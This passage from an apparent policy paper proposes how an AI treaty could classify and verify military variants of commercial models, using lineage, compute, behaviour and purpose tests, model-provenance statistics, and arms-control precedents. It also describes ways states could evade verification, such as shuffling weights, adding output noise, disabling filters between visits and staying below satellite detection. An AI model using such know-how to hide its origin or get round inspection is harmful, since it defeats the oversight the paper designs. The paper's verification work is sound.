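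An AI treaty should likewise name the exempt services and cover everything else. The drafters would have to decide whether to exempt civilian intelligence agencies, border guards and police, which states may want on the list for reasons that have little to do with war. Each addition would widen the exemption, but states would at least have to argue for it openly.

The distinction also has to work inside a defence ministry. The US Navy lists humanitarian response among the P-8A's missions. On a relief flight, the military crew and operator would suggest that the plane was a state aircraft, even though the flight had nothing to do with fighting. "Military services" is thus broader than "military operations" and could include payroll. Drafters who want the treaty to cover payroll should write "operations" in the military exclusion and say whether that includes intelligence and training exercises.

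### Sole, main or any military use

The hypothetical variant has one owner and three jobs, so the treaty must also say how much military use is enough. Suppose that in one month it handles these amounts of work:

| Job | Requests | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 80,000 (80%) | 80 million (17%) |
| Intelligence analysis | 19,000 (19%) | 380 million (79%) |
| Target selection | 1,000 (1%) | 20 million (4%) |

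If payroll counts as civilian, the variant fails a sole-use test. Under an any-use test, the 1,000 targeting requests would exempt the whole installation. The result of a main-use test depends on whether use is measured in requests, most of which are for payroll, or in tokens, most of which are for intelligence analysis. Neither measure reflects the consequences, which could be greater for one targeting request than for a year of salary claims.

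Existing law contains versions of both the sole-use and the main-use test. EU states can exempt some military purchases from the usual procurement rules. Heuninckx (2014) explains that a product with essentially identical civilian applications qualifies for this exemption only if the buyer intends it solely for military use and its characteristics show that it was specifically designed, or substantially modified, for that use. The ministry's variant would fail because it is also used for payroll, and an unmodified commercial model would fail because it was not designed for military use.

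The EU's Court of Justice applied a main-use test in a customs case about an imported gun turret. According to TaxLive, the turret belonged in the category for armoured vehicles if it was "principally" intended for them, and the national court had to decide this from the turret's objective characteristics. The importer had used it to build armoured vehicles, but that was not decisive. The test works for a turret because its shape and fittings limit where it can be mounted, but a general-purpose model has few comparable features.

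The Chicago Convention allows an aircraft to be reclassified for each flight. This handles much mixed use, although a single flight may still carry both soldiers and paying passengers. A model is more like a flight that always carries both, because it can serve the payroll office and the targeting team in the same second, using the same weights on the same chips.

A sole-use test is the best starting point because separating a model's uses is cheap. A ministry can run one copy for payroll and another for targeting, and exempt only the second. To separate an aircraft's uses in the same way, it would have to buy a second aircraft. Separate installations would also let inspectors visit the payroll system without entering the targeting one.

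Applied literally, though, the rule would be too harsh for any defence ministry to accept, since one analyst who asked the targeting system about holiday pay would end its exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful precedent. Its definition of a production facility excludes a plant that makes a listed chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided the chemical is no more than 3% of the output and the plant is open to declaration and inspection. A treaty could similarly allow an exempt installation to do a small, declared share of civilian work. The allowance should not apply in reverse, or a civilian system could gain the exemption by doing 3% of its work for an army.

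## Checking a declared classification

The lineage, compute and function tests all rely on facts that the developer or the government holds. An inspector would usually receive these facts as a declaration. A company might declare that a government variant is only its commercial model running in another cloud, so there is nothing new to test. A government might declare that a variant is a separate military system that was not derived from any civilian model.

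An inspector has to establish that every weight is the same to confirm that only the hosting changed, but only has to find a shared ancestor to refute a claim that the variant is separate from the commercial model under the lineage test.

### Matching the files

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the agency's weights matches the one the company registered for its commercial model, the files are identical. An agency could give the hash to a foreign inspector because the inspector could learn nothing useful about the weights from it.

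A hash mismatch proves little, because the hash changes completely whether someone alters one weight out of 100 billion, saves the same weights in another format, or adds a line of descriptive text to the file. Companies could avoid most false alarms by hashing each table of weights separately in an agreed format, which would also show which tables had changed.

A hash match covers only the hashed files, so it would miss a low-rank adapter stored in a separate file. The inspector needs a hash of every model file that the system loads, and some assurance that the computer is running those files. Cleared staff could provide that assurance by loading the files while the inspector watches. Filters and standing instructions need a separate check.

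### Comparing the weights

When the hashes differ, a statistical comparison can show whether two models share an ancestor. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two sets of weights were trained from separate random starting points.

Their method uses a quirk of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of units, and the order of the units is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves their connections too, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two models that started separately have no reason to keep similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them where they were, so a variant inherits its base model's order. The test has four steps:

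1. Take the same table of weights from one layer of each model. Each row belongs to one unit.
2. Measure how similar every row in one table is to every row in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with row 1 matched to row 1, row 2 to row 2, and so on.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of so close a match if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

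Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 openly available models with the same 7-billion-weight design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. In the published examples, related pairs had p-values too small for the software to represent, while unrelated pairs had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60.

The result also held after heavy fine-tuning. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its ancestor Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Since the two models are the same size, the added compute was also roughly 37.5%, above the EU's one-third threshold. A variant could therefore count as a new model under the compute test and still have an ancestor that an inspector can identify.

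A government could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning to hide the model's ancestor. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for that case. Each layer has two tables whose units an engineer apparently has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working properly. The test pairs up the two models' units once for each table, using the numbers the tables produce on sample text, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so any agreement remains.

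This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked when the researchers replaced parts of a model, one layer at a time, with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the originals. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used to make a 3-billion-weight one.

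A tiny p-value is close to conclusive evidence against a claim that two models are separate. A high p-value supports the claim only if the inspector compared the variant with the right candidates, so companies would have to deposit the weights from each large pre-training run. The test also can't distinguish a parent model from a sibling. That doesn't affect a lineage test based on the pre-training run, but the result doesn't show which version the company started from, and so where to begin counting added compute.

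The main obstacle is access, because the test requires both sets of weights and one is on a classified network. Cleared staff could run an agreed program there and release only the p-value. They would also have to compare hashes of the tested files with hashes of the files in use, because otherwise the agency could submit an unrelated model.

### Comparing the outputs

An inspector without the weights can still query the variant. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares a suspected descendant with its supposed parent and with unrelated models, which serve as controls. The tester gives every model the same short, random prompts and records only the next token each one produces. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

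The measure is the share of prompts on which two models agree:

agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Suppose a variant matches the company's base model on 55% of 3,000 prompts and the most similar control on 42%. The standard error of that 13-point gap is about 1.3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester concludes that the variant is descended from the base model only if it matches the base model more often than it matches every control, by a margin that is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

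The researchers tested this on more than 600 models in two collections. The table shows precision (the share of positive results that were correct) and recall (the share of real descendants that the test identified).

| Prompts | Precision, models with 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
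| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts catch more descendants but also pick up weak similarities between models that have no common origin. These figures come from a search across many possible parents. When the tester named one parent in advance, as an inspector would, precision rose to nearly 100% and recall stayed about the same. A positive result is therefore strong evidence against a claim that two models are separate. A negative result supports that claim only weakly, because even with 3,000 prompts the test missed 10–20% of real descendants.

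Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. An inspector testing a frontier model would have few comparable models to use as controls, and all the models tested in the study were much smaller than that.

Heavy fine-tuning weakens comparisons of outputs more than comparisons of weights. Nikolić and colleagues expect false negatives for extensively changed models. Zhu and colleagues, using a different output measure, found that CodeLlama, a programming model made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the separately trained original Llama did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also warns that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable.

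The study also doesn't cover deliberate evasion. An agency could add noise to the variant's answers, and an innocent setting might have the same effect. For example, if the system begins every answer with a classification marking, its first token will almost never match the base model's.

*Stemma* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a test that counts two installations as related if they run the same model or if one's model derives from the other's, even when their settings differ. The inspector needs next-token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect model. The test still assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to recognise the test questions. It also gives the same result for an unchanged model and a fine-tuned one, so it can't confirm that a company changed only the hosting.

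### Detecting distillation

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it began from its own random weights, so comparing weights would not reveal its teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) treats finding a model's teacher as a separate problem from finding its ancestor.

One way to test whether a suspect model was distilled from a particular teacher model is to compare it with models whose training history is known. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train some models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then check which group the suspect model resembles. With a 7-billion-weight teacher and 3-billion-weight suspects, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level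 of 0.02, which allows about 2 false alarms in 100 independent models. The result is preliminary and covers only one teacher, and an inspector would have to train comparison models for every teacher under suspicion.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation as quite difficult without an earlier copy of the suspected model, but finds it more tractable when the tester can compare the model before and after the training in question. A treaty could require developers to keep such copies. Even then, the candidate teacher models may have been distilled from one another, which would make it hard to identify the one used to train the suspected model.

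A developer can also plant a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in its model's choice of words. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models trained on watermarked text learned the pattern strongly enough for a test to detect it, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ in the best case. A watermark helps a company catch outsiders who copy its model, but it would do little against a company hiding the origin of its own military variant, because the company could switch off the watermark before generating the training data. Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which further fine-tuning removed a learned watermark.

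### Training records, contracts and access lists

For the compute test, the best evidence is a set of records that would be hard to falsify together. The data centre's job logs show which chips ran and when. Electricity bills or cloud invoices provide an independent check on total compute, and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, show how the model changed during training.

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. If the logs cover only 600,000 of those, 120,000 are unexplained. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chips, the unexplained hours could supply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 18 times the fine-tuning run in the earlier example. The inspector could reasonably ask whether anyone had used those hours for training, but would not know that from the gap alone.

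Cleared staff could check the training records more closely by starting from one checkpoint, repeating a short stretch of the recorded training, and comparing the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. A close match would support the account of that stretch. It could not rule out further training at a site missing from the records, although a difference between the final checkpoint and the installed model would show that the records were incomplete.

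External signs are much less useful for checking variants. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper on telling civilian from military foundation models, suggests that satellites and sensors could detect the power, water and heat that frontier training requires. But sixteen chips could finish the fine-tuning run in the earlier example in under three weeks, and a run that small would be too small for satellites to detect. Hickey also points out that fine-tuning data reveal more about a developer's aims than pre-training data do, so they are the records an intelligence agency would least want to show.

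Contracts are the natural evidence of a variant's purpose. A dated contract can show who commissioned the variant, what tasks they specified, whether the company may sell it to anyone else, and whether the work began before or after pre-training. If a government declares a translation system but the contract requires a link to a targeting program, the declaration is false or out of date. A contract that matches the declaration is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it, because the parties can amend the contract or put the sensitive tasks in a secret annex.

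Access lists give more direct evidence of actual use. If a ministry declares a payroll system, the list should contain pay clerks and perhaps a few technicians, and the ministry would need to explain any accounts for an artillery unit. But an entry on the list may be a program, which could pass the variant's answers to thousands of people or to a weapon. The inspector should therefore also ask for a list of connected software, and compare both lists with the system's login records. People can still share passwords, and an officer with a legitimate account can ask about anything. Only the prompts would reveal that, and an agency is unlikely to let an inspector read them.

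### Bombers, tankers and trainers

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with aircraft, because a bomber and a tanker can share an airframe. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles. Neither state ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

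Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), whose text the Federation of American Scientists publishes, every bomber of a listed type, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95, counts as a heavy bomber by default. An aircraft is exempt only if it has "functionally related observable differences" which indicate that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side must be able to verify these differences by national technical means, such as satellites, aided by cooperative measures where appropriate.

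The difference had to be visible and had to indicate what the aircraft could not do, so a different paint scheme would not have been enough. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers and promised to give them such differences within six months of SALT II's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never formally began.

The negotiators made two useful exceptions. They agreed that the Tupolev-142, in its current anti-submarine configuration, was a different type from the listed bombers, so it did not have to meet the test. They also accepted a weaker standard for existing aircraft that both sides already counted as heavy bombers but that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. These aircraft needed only a visible external difference, whether or not it affected their function, to stay out of the category for cruise-missile carriers.

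SALT II also barred each side from converting unarmed drones into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or such missiles into unarmed drones.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, dealt with training aircraft that could also fight. It allowed each of two groups of states 6,800 combat aircraft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). A state could remove some trainers from the count by disarming them, under conditions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*:

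- Only seven models qualified, including the MiG-21U and MiG-25U, and the list was final.
- Each state could reclassify at most 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us.
- It had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force.
- It had to remove weapon mounts, firing controls, electronic-warfare and reconnaissance equipment, and any aiming equipment that the aircraft did not need for navigation or flight control. It also had to take out the related wiring or, where that was impracticable, cut sections from it.
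- At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, it had to send the other states a diagram, a list of parts, and photographs showing each part in place and the same spot after its removal.

Other states could inspect the certification. They then had 30 days after being notified of its completion to report an ambiguity. If they reported one, the aircraft continued to count until the states resolved it. Trainer aircraft that had never carried the listed equipment did not have to be disarmed but still needed certification. Reclassified aircraft remained open to later inspection.

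### Observable differences in a model

The most important differences between variants of a model are in the weights and software, where nobody outside the building can observe them. A model has no visible feature that indicates its function, as a bomb bay does on an aircraft. The file for a variant that refuses to discuss weapons can be exactly as large as the file for one that selects targets, and both can run on the same chips. Some differences, such as a separate data centre, are easy to see but don't show what the model can do.

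The table sets out some candidates. The times are rough estimates for a well-equipped government.

| Difference | Does it limit what the system can do? | How an inspector could observe it | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks weapons questions | Yes, while it is on | Testing the installed system | Minutes |
| Refusal training | Partly | Testing the base model and variant together | Hours or days |
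| No data link to weapons or targeting software | Yes, for automatic use | Inspecting the site and its network | Hours to weeks |
| Too few chips for large-scale use | Yes, in quantity | Counting the chips on site | Weeks or months |

Safeguards fail the aircraft standard because they are too easy to change. A training aircraft with its weapon mounts and wiring removed would need parts and workshop time before it could fight again, but an agency could switch off a model's filter as soon as the inspector left and restore it before the next visit. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal training, and the agency could keep an unrestricted copy of the model on another disk.

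Hickey rates other states' ability to tell civilian from military use as high for military hardware, medium for software and very low for algorithms. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. These limits helped the United States signal that it was defending against Iran and not Russia. A general-purpose model has fewer such limits, so Hickey prefers restrictions on weapons platforms to restrictions on models.

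That advice suits a treaty on weapons better than one on AI development. Inspectors could confirm that a variant has no connection to a missile launcher, but they would learn nothing about how the company trained it. Even without a connection, an officer could read the model's answer and type the coordinates into another machine.

Hickey, then at OpenAI, judged in 2024 that armed forces had integrated foundation models only to a very limited extent. He thought civilian and military models might remain clearly different if they became more specialised. Since then, the two markets seem to have moved closer together. Agencies now use commercial models on classified networks, and the Pentagon offers versions of them on GenAI.mil. As the markets converge, an inspector can infer less from the kind of model a government has bought.

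The paper proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. States, probably starting with allies, would examine each other's models through agreed tests and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Inspectors would regularly see a model's answers instead of observing the system from outside. This would work best for models sold to the public, which foreign inspectors can test without learning secrets. Hickey accepts that governments may withhold results from military models, for example if a test showed that a model could track mobile nuclear launchers.

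He also considers having models identify themselves, as physical markers identify weapons, but warns that someone could manipulate a digital identity. A registered hash avoids part of this problem because it is computed from the file itself rather than read from a label inside it. The hash resembles SALT II's weaker standard for existing bombers because it identifies the model without showing what the model can do.

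A treaty could borrow more from the aircraft rules' procedure than from their physical tests. SALT II and the European treaty both counted an aircraft until its owner met the conditions for removing it from the count. A variant could likewise remain covered until its government declared a purpose, registered the hashes of its model files, listed its connections and gave other states time to object. Any change to the files or connections would require a new declaration. Disarmed trainer aircraft could go months between inspections, but a variant would need unannounced checks or tamper-resistant on-site monitoring, because its operator could change the software between visits.

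## Combining the tests and classifying five variants

The tests can disagree even when a declaration is honest and complete, so a treaty needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. A model that a company lightly fine-tunes for an intelligence agency may count as the same model as its base by descent and compute, but as different by what it refuses and as military by purpose. The combination rules, model clause and classifications below are proposals, not existing law.

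A rule for combining the tests can fail in two ways. It can wrongly exempt a civilian development, which lets a company train a commercial product without reporting or testing it, or wrongly expose a military one, which lets foreign inspectors see secret work with no bearing on anything the company sells to the public.

### Three ways to combine the tests

An any-test rule exempts a variant as separate if any test classifies it that way, while an all-tests rule exempts it only if every test does. Under a sequential rule, lineage creates a presumption that the variant belongs to the civilian development, added compute or changed behaviour triggers a review, and purpose determines which duties the treaty lifts.

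The first two rules produce very different error rates. Suppose each of three tests misjudges one variant in ten, and their errors are independent. The any-test rule would wrongly exempt 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of civilian variants and wrongly expose 0.1³ = 0.1% of military ones. The all-tests rule would reverse those figures. In practice, the any-test rule would do worse, because a company would need to satisfy only the easiest test, which is purpose.

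Governments that buy variants from commercial companies, especially the United States, would probably favour the any-test rule. Their suppliers probably would too, because a defence contract would exempt the variant's training from the treaty. A company with no defence customers would have reason to object, because its competitors could do exempt work that later improved their commercial products.

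The all-tests rule would never exempt a fine-tuned variant, because such a variant always shares an ancestor with its base. Only a model that a government had pre-trained separately could be exempt. States without frontier AI companies might favour the rule because it would give them access to other countries' programmes. A state whose army already pre-trained its own models might favour it even more, since its rivals' variants would be open to inspection and its own models would not. Other governments would then have a reason to start secret pre-training programmes.

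Mistakes under the sequence do less harm. An error about purpose wrongly lifts or keeps the use duties on one installation, and an error about compute causes an unnecessary review or misses a needed one. The sequence favours exposure for training and exemption for use. It would suit companies that mostly sell hosting-only products to governments, because those products would need no review. It would also suit states that worry about the next large training run and do not expect to see inside a rival's headquarters. The strongest opposition would come from agencies that plan to retrain models heavily and do not want to report on the results in any form.

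### A model clause

In the following clause, a covered model is one whose pre-training falls under the treaty's development duties.

> 1. A model counts as part of the same development as a covered model if its weights derive from the covered model's pre-training run, or if someone generated or obtained the covered model's outputs to train it. It stops counting when the Party shows that the model lacks the abilities that the development duties control.
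> 2. Before a Party uses such a model, the Party's cleared staff shall review it if the training added since the last review exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, including computation used to generate training data; if agreed tests show a change beyond agreed limits; or if anyone has loosened its safeguards.
> 3. Use duties do not apply to an installation that the Party has declared for listed military operations, as long as its use matches the declaration.
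> 4. Paragraph 3 does not lift any development duty, or any duty on the covered model or its other descendants.

The phrase "counts as part of the same development" creates a presumption, and "when the Party shows" puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to rebut it. The presumption in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is harsher, because unauthorised training that breaks the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the definition includes no way to rebut this. Both texts use a measurable fact in place of an intention that nobody can prove.

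The words "in order to train it" cover distilled models but not models whose training data happened to include some chatbot text from the web. The reference to abilities lets the treaty exclude narrow descendants of covered models. For example, a model that can only read licence plates has no dangerous skill left to test.

"Cleared staff" keeps foreign inspectors off the secret network, and "since the last review" makes the compute count a running total.

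The phrase on training data closes a gap in earlier rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that US Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act does count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, as activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Read literally, that wording might exclude training that only makes a model refuse less, since this adds no capability. A company could also argue that training done after the base model's public release does not count. The clause does not require training to add capability or to take place before release.

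The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same as the one above which Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs, and 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to reach it. A fixed limit works better than a share of the base model's compute, because shares give odd results for small models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) mentions Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Swift would count as a new model under any relative limit, although it used a tiny amount of compute compared with a frontier run.

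Heim and Koessler also consider it impractical to measure fine-tuning compute, because many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. That is a good objection to counting fine-tuning compute for every commercial model, but a government has far fewer variants and can require its contractors to log the compute they use.

The safeguards wording sets no minimum amount of training, so it also covers switching off a filter. In paragraph 3, the word "installation" keeps a copy used for payroll covered even when the same weights select targets elsewhere. The word "listed" prevents a state from declaring "all lawful purposes". Paragraph 4 applies divided treatment and stops the exemption from spreading to the public model.

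### Five variants under every test

The table classifies five variants of the commercial model from the earlier compute example, which had 200 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute column applies the one-third rule. The purpose column assumes the treaty lists intelligence analysis among military operations.

| Variant | Lineage | Added compute | Behaviour | Purpose | Any-test rule | All-tests rule | Sequence |
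|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unchanged weights in a government cloud | Same | None: same | Same | Civilian | Covered | Covered | Covered, no review |
| (b) Unchanged weights with fewer safeguards | Same | None: same | Different in refusals only | Military | Exempt | Covered | Review, then use duties lifted |
| (c) Light fine-tuning by the company for intelligence users | Same | 2.4 × 10²² (0.005%): same | Different, mainly in refusals | Military | Exempt | Covered | Review, then use duties lifted |
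| (d) Heavy training on classified data at a government site | Same | 2 × 10²⁶ (40%): new | Different, with new skills | Military | Exempt | Covered | Review, then use duties lifted |
| (e) Small targeting model distilled by a contractor | Same only if outputs count | 4.2 × 10²² (0.008%): same, if the teacher is the base | Different and much narrower | Military | Exempt | Covered only if outputs count | Use duties lifted, and development duties may end |

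Variant (a) resembles ChatGPT Gov. The classification assumes that OpenAI changed neither the weights nor the filters and that agencies use the product for office work. It is the only variant for which every test gives the same result. If a defence ministry used the same product to rank targets, the result of the purpose test would change, and the any-test rule would exempt the same weights that the public uses, whereas the sequence would lift only the use duties on the ministry's installation.

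The closest product to variant (b) is Claude Mythos, compared with Claude Fable, assuming that the two share every weight and that an intelligence agency runs Mythos on a secret network. The lineage and compute tests would not detect a change, and the behavioural test would detect one only if evaluators measure refusals. The review could be short if the developer has already tested the base model without its filters, because the agency's staff would then need only to confirm that the weights match and check who can log in.

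Variant (c) is based on Claude Gov. Court documents show that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, but the base model, the compute and the agencies' exact use are assumptions. The compute assumption has little effect on the classification. Even if Anthropic had used a hundred times as much compute as the table assumes, the total would be about 0.5% of the base model's compute, and the loosened refusals would have triggered a review regardless of the amount. The assumption about use matters more, because the exemption would not cover an agency's personnel work.

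Variant (d) resembles the Pentagon's reported plan to train models on classified material, which has produced no confirmed product. The compute figure is invented and equals the combined compute of the two reinforcement-learning programmes in the earlier example. Lineage is the only test that gives a different result from the others. The government has added two-fifths as much compute as the company originally used, yet the all-tests rule treats its model the same as ChatGPT Gov. Under the sequence, the ministry must meet the development duties for what it added, and its own staff carry out the tests.

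A training run of this size would be hard to conceal completely. At the per-chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million H100 chip-hours, or 26,000 chips running for 90 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 such chips, and may miss smaller ones. A ministry could therefore stay below 10 megawatts by using 5,000 chips for about 15 months.

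If the ministry declared the site, it could also prove some facts about the training without revealing the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure devices for AI data centres that would let an army make verifiable claims about the techniques it had used to reduce a model's risks. The technology is immature, and in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to be able to circumvent checks built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress.

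No product described so far closely matches variant (e). Defense Llama comes nearest, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as a tool for command and targeting, but its weights derive directly from Llama's. Variant (e) is assumed to have 3 billion weights, to have started from random values, and to have learned from 100 billion tokens that the commercial model wrote. It runs on a vehicle and ranks possible targets from sensor reports. The compute has two parts:

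- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP
- generating the teacher's text: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²² FLOP

The teacher's share of the total is about 22 times as large as the student's, so a contractor that reported only the student's training would leave out almost all of the total. If the treaty did not count training on another model's outputs as descent, the student would have no base model. The compute test would have nothing to compare it with, and even the all-tests rule would exempt it.

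Hickey notes that drones need fast responses and can carry only limited computing hardware, so their models differ from the assistants that run in large data centres. Variant (e) would therefore be the easiest of the five to recognise as military and the hardest to trace back to a commercial model.

Under the sequence, the state could end the development duties by showing that such a small model cannot help anyone design a pathogen or attack a network. The fewest duties under the AI treaty would then apply to the model that helps choose targets. This is defensible only if other rules cover the model, because its danger comes from being part of a weapon.

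Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose criteria that could identify such cases. They want closer oversight of a military system if it meets two conditions:

- It needs machine learning to function and poses risks specific to that technology, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain.
- Its machine learning contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises.

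Variant (e) meets both conditions. Variant (d) would meet them if it planned strikes, and variant (c) would if officers used its summaries to pick targets. Variant (a) would not meet them. A treaty could lift its use duties for a system that met both conditions, but only if the state tested that system as a weapon.

### When the variant or its base model changes

Agencies will retrain their variants, so states have to update their declarations. A state could give notice each time the training added since its last notice passed 10²² FLOP, and register hashes of the new files. The assumed training of variant (c) would require a notice. So would variant (e)'s, but only because the count includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text.

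The timing of a notice could reveal a secret. If an agency reported extra training in a particular language a week before an operation, a rival might guess where it would take place. To reduce this risk, the state could report all its changes together on fixed dates, while cleared staff still reviewed the model before use, as the clause requires. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days, and the same interval would suit variants. It also lets the technical body approve a set of small modifications before a training run starts. The state then reports each modification as it happens. An agency could similarly get advance approval for routine updates up to a stated total.

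For monitored deployments, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests an attestation that the deployed model matches the one from the declared training run, so that nobody can fine-tune it in between without being detected. On a secret network, cleared staff or a tamper-resistant device would have to produce the attestation.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a variant began revealing secrets to users who lack clearance, its agency should be able to install a fix at once and complete the review within, say, 30 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes a similar allowance for emergency movements of chips, which states report as soon as practicable.

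If a new generation of the base model is only the old model fine-tuned again and given a higher version number, the ancestor is the same and the running total continues. If the company pre-trained a new model, the variant built from it has a new ancestor and needs a new declaration. The old variant keeps its classification for as long as the agency runs it.

Evaluators should compare the new variant with the variant it replaces as well as with its own base model. Suppose the old variant completed 65% of a set of hacking tasks, the new base model completes 88% without its safeguards, and the new variant completes 90%. The 2-point difference from the base model suggests that the agency's training added little. But switching variants immediately raises the agency's completion rate by 25 points, which may call for tighter access even though the company's tests of the new base model already covered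 most of the gain.

The limits will also change. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, suggestions for how often to revise compute thresholds range from yearly, at a meeting in Geneva, to every couple of months. Frequent changes would be disruptive if each one reclassified every installed variant. New limits could instead apply to a variant when an agency next retrains it, or after a year at the latest.

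If a company wants to sell a military variant to civilian customers, the exemption should end before delivery. The company would have to open the sealed development records, finish any tests still due on the added training, and restore safeguards suited to the new users. Sale to an allied army would require a declaration by that ally, because one state cannot promise how another will use the model. If someone stole or published the weights, the state should have to report the loss immediately, since the copies could not be recovered.

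Hardware might eventually enforce some of these boundaries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices that restrict models trained on them to approved hardware, to keep civilian models out of secret military systems. The same restriction could keep a military variant out of a commercial data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) speculates that a device might also detect military use, such as operating a drone, and shut itself down. An army would be reluctant to depend on chips that might shut down during a battle.

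### Who decides a dispute

Drafters could borrow the timetable proposed by Scher and colleagues. A state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain, compared with ten days to explain under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the concerned state can ask the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, to approve a challenge inspection. The inspected state must then grant access within 24 hours. It has a say in who the inspectors are and faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory.

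Five days should be enough to compare hashes or run a statistical test on two sets of weights, though a full comparison of behaviour would probably take longer. The council's consensus rule is a more serious weakness, because the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own variant, and those two countries probably have the variants other states most want to question.

It would help to decide the technical facts separately from the variant's purpose. A panel of three technical experts, one chosen by each side and the third by those two, could make binding findings on descent, added compute and loosened safeguards. The council would decide only whether the declared purpose qualified for the exemption. If the council could not agree, the variant would remain covered, much as a disputed trainer aircraft continued to count under the European treaty on conventional forces.

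The agency could keep running the variant during the dispute, because no government would switch off a system in wartime just because a rival complained. It would still have to meet the development duties. If it refused to run the agreed comparisons, the panel could count the refusal against it. Baker and colleagues note that states could define such a refusal as a violation in itself and presume that it conceals another, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule would be fair if the agency refused to provide a hash, but much less fair if it refused a request to see classified training data.

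### Published proposals on derivative models

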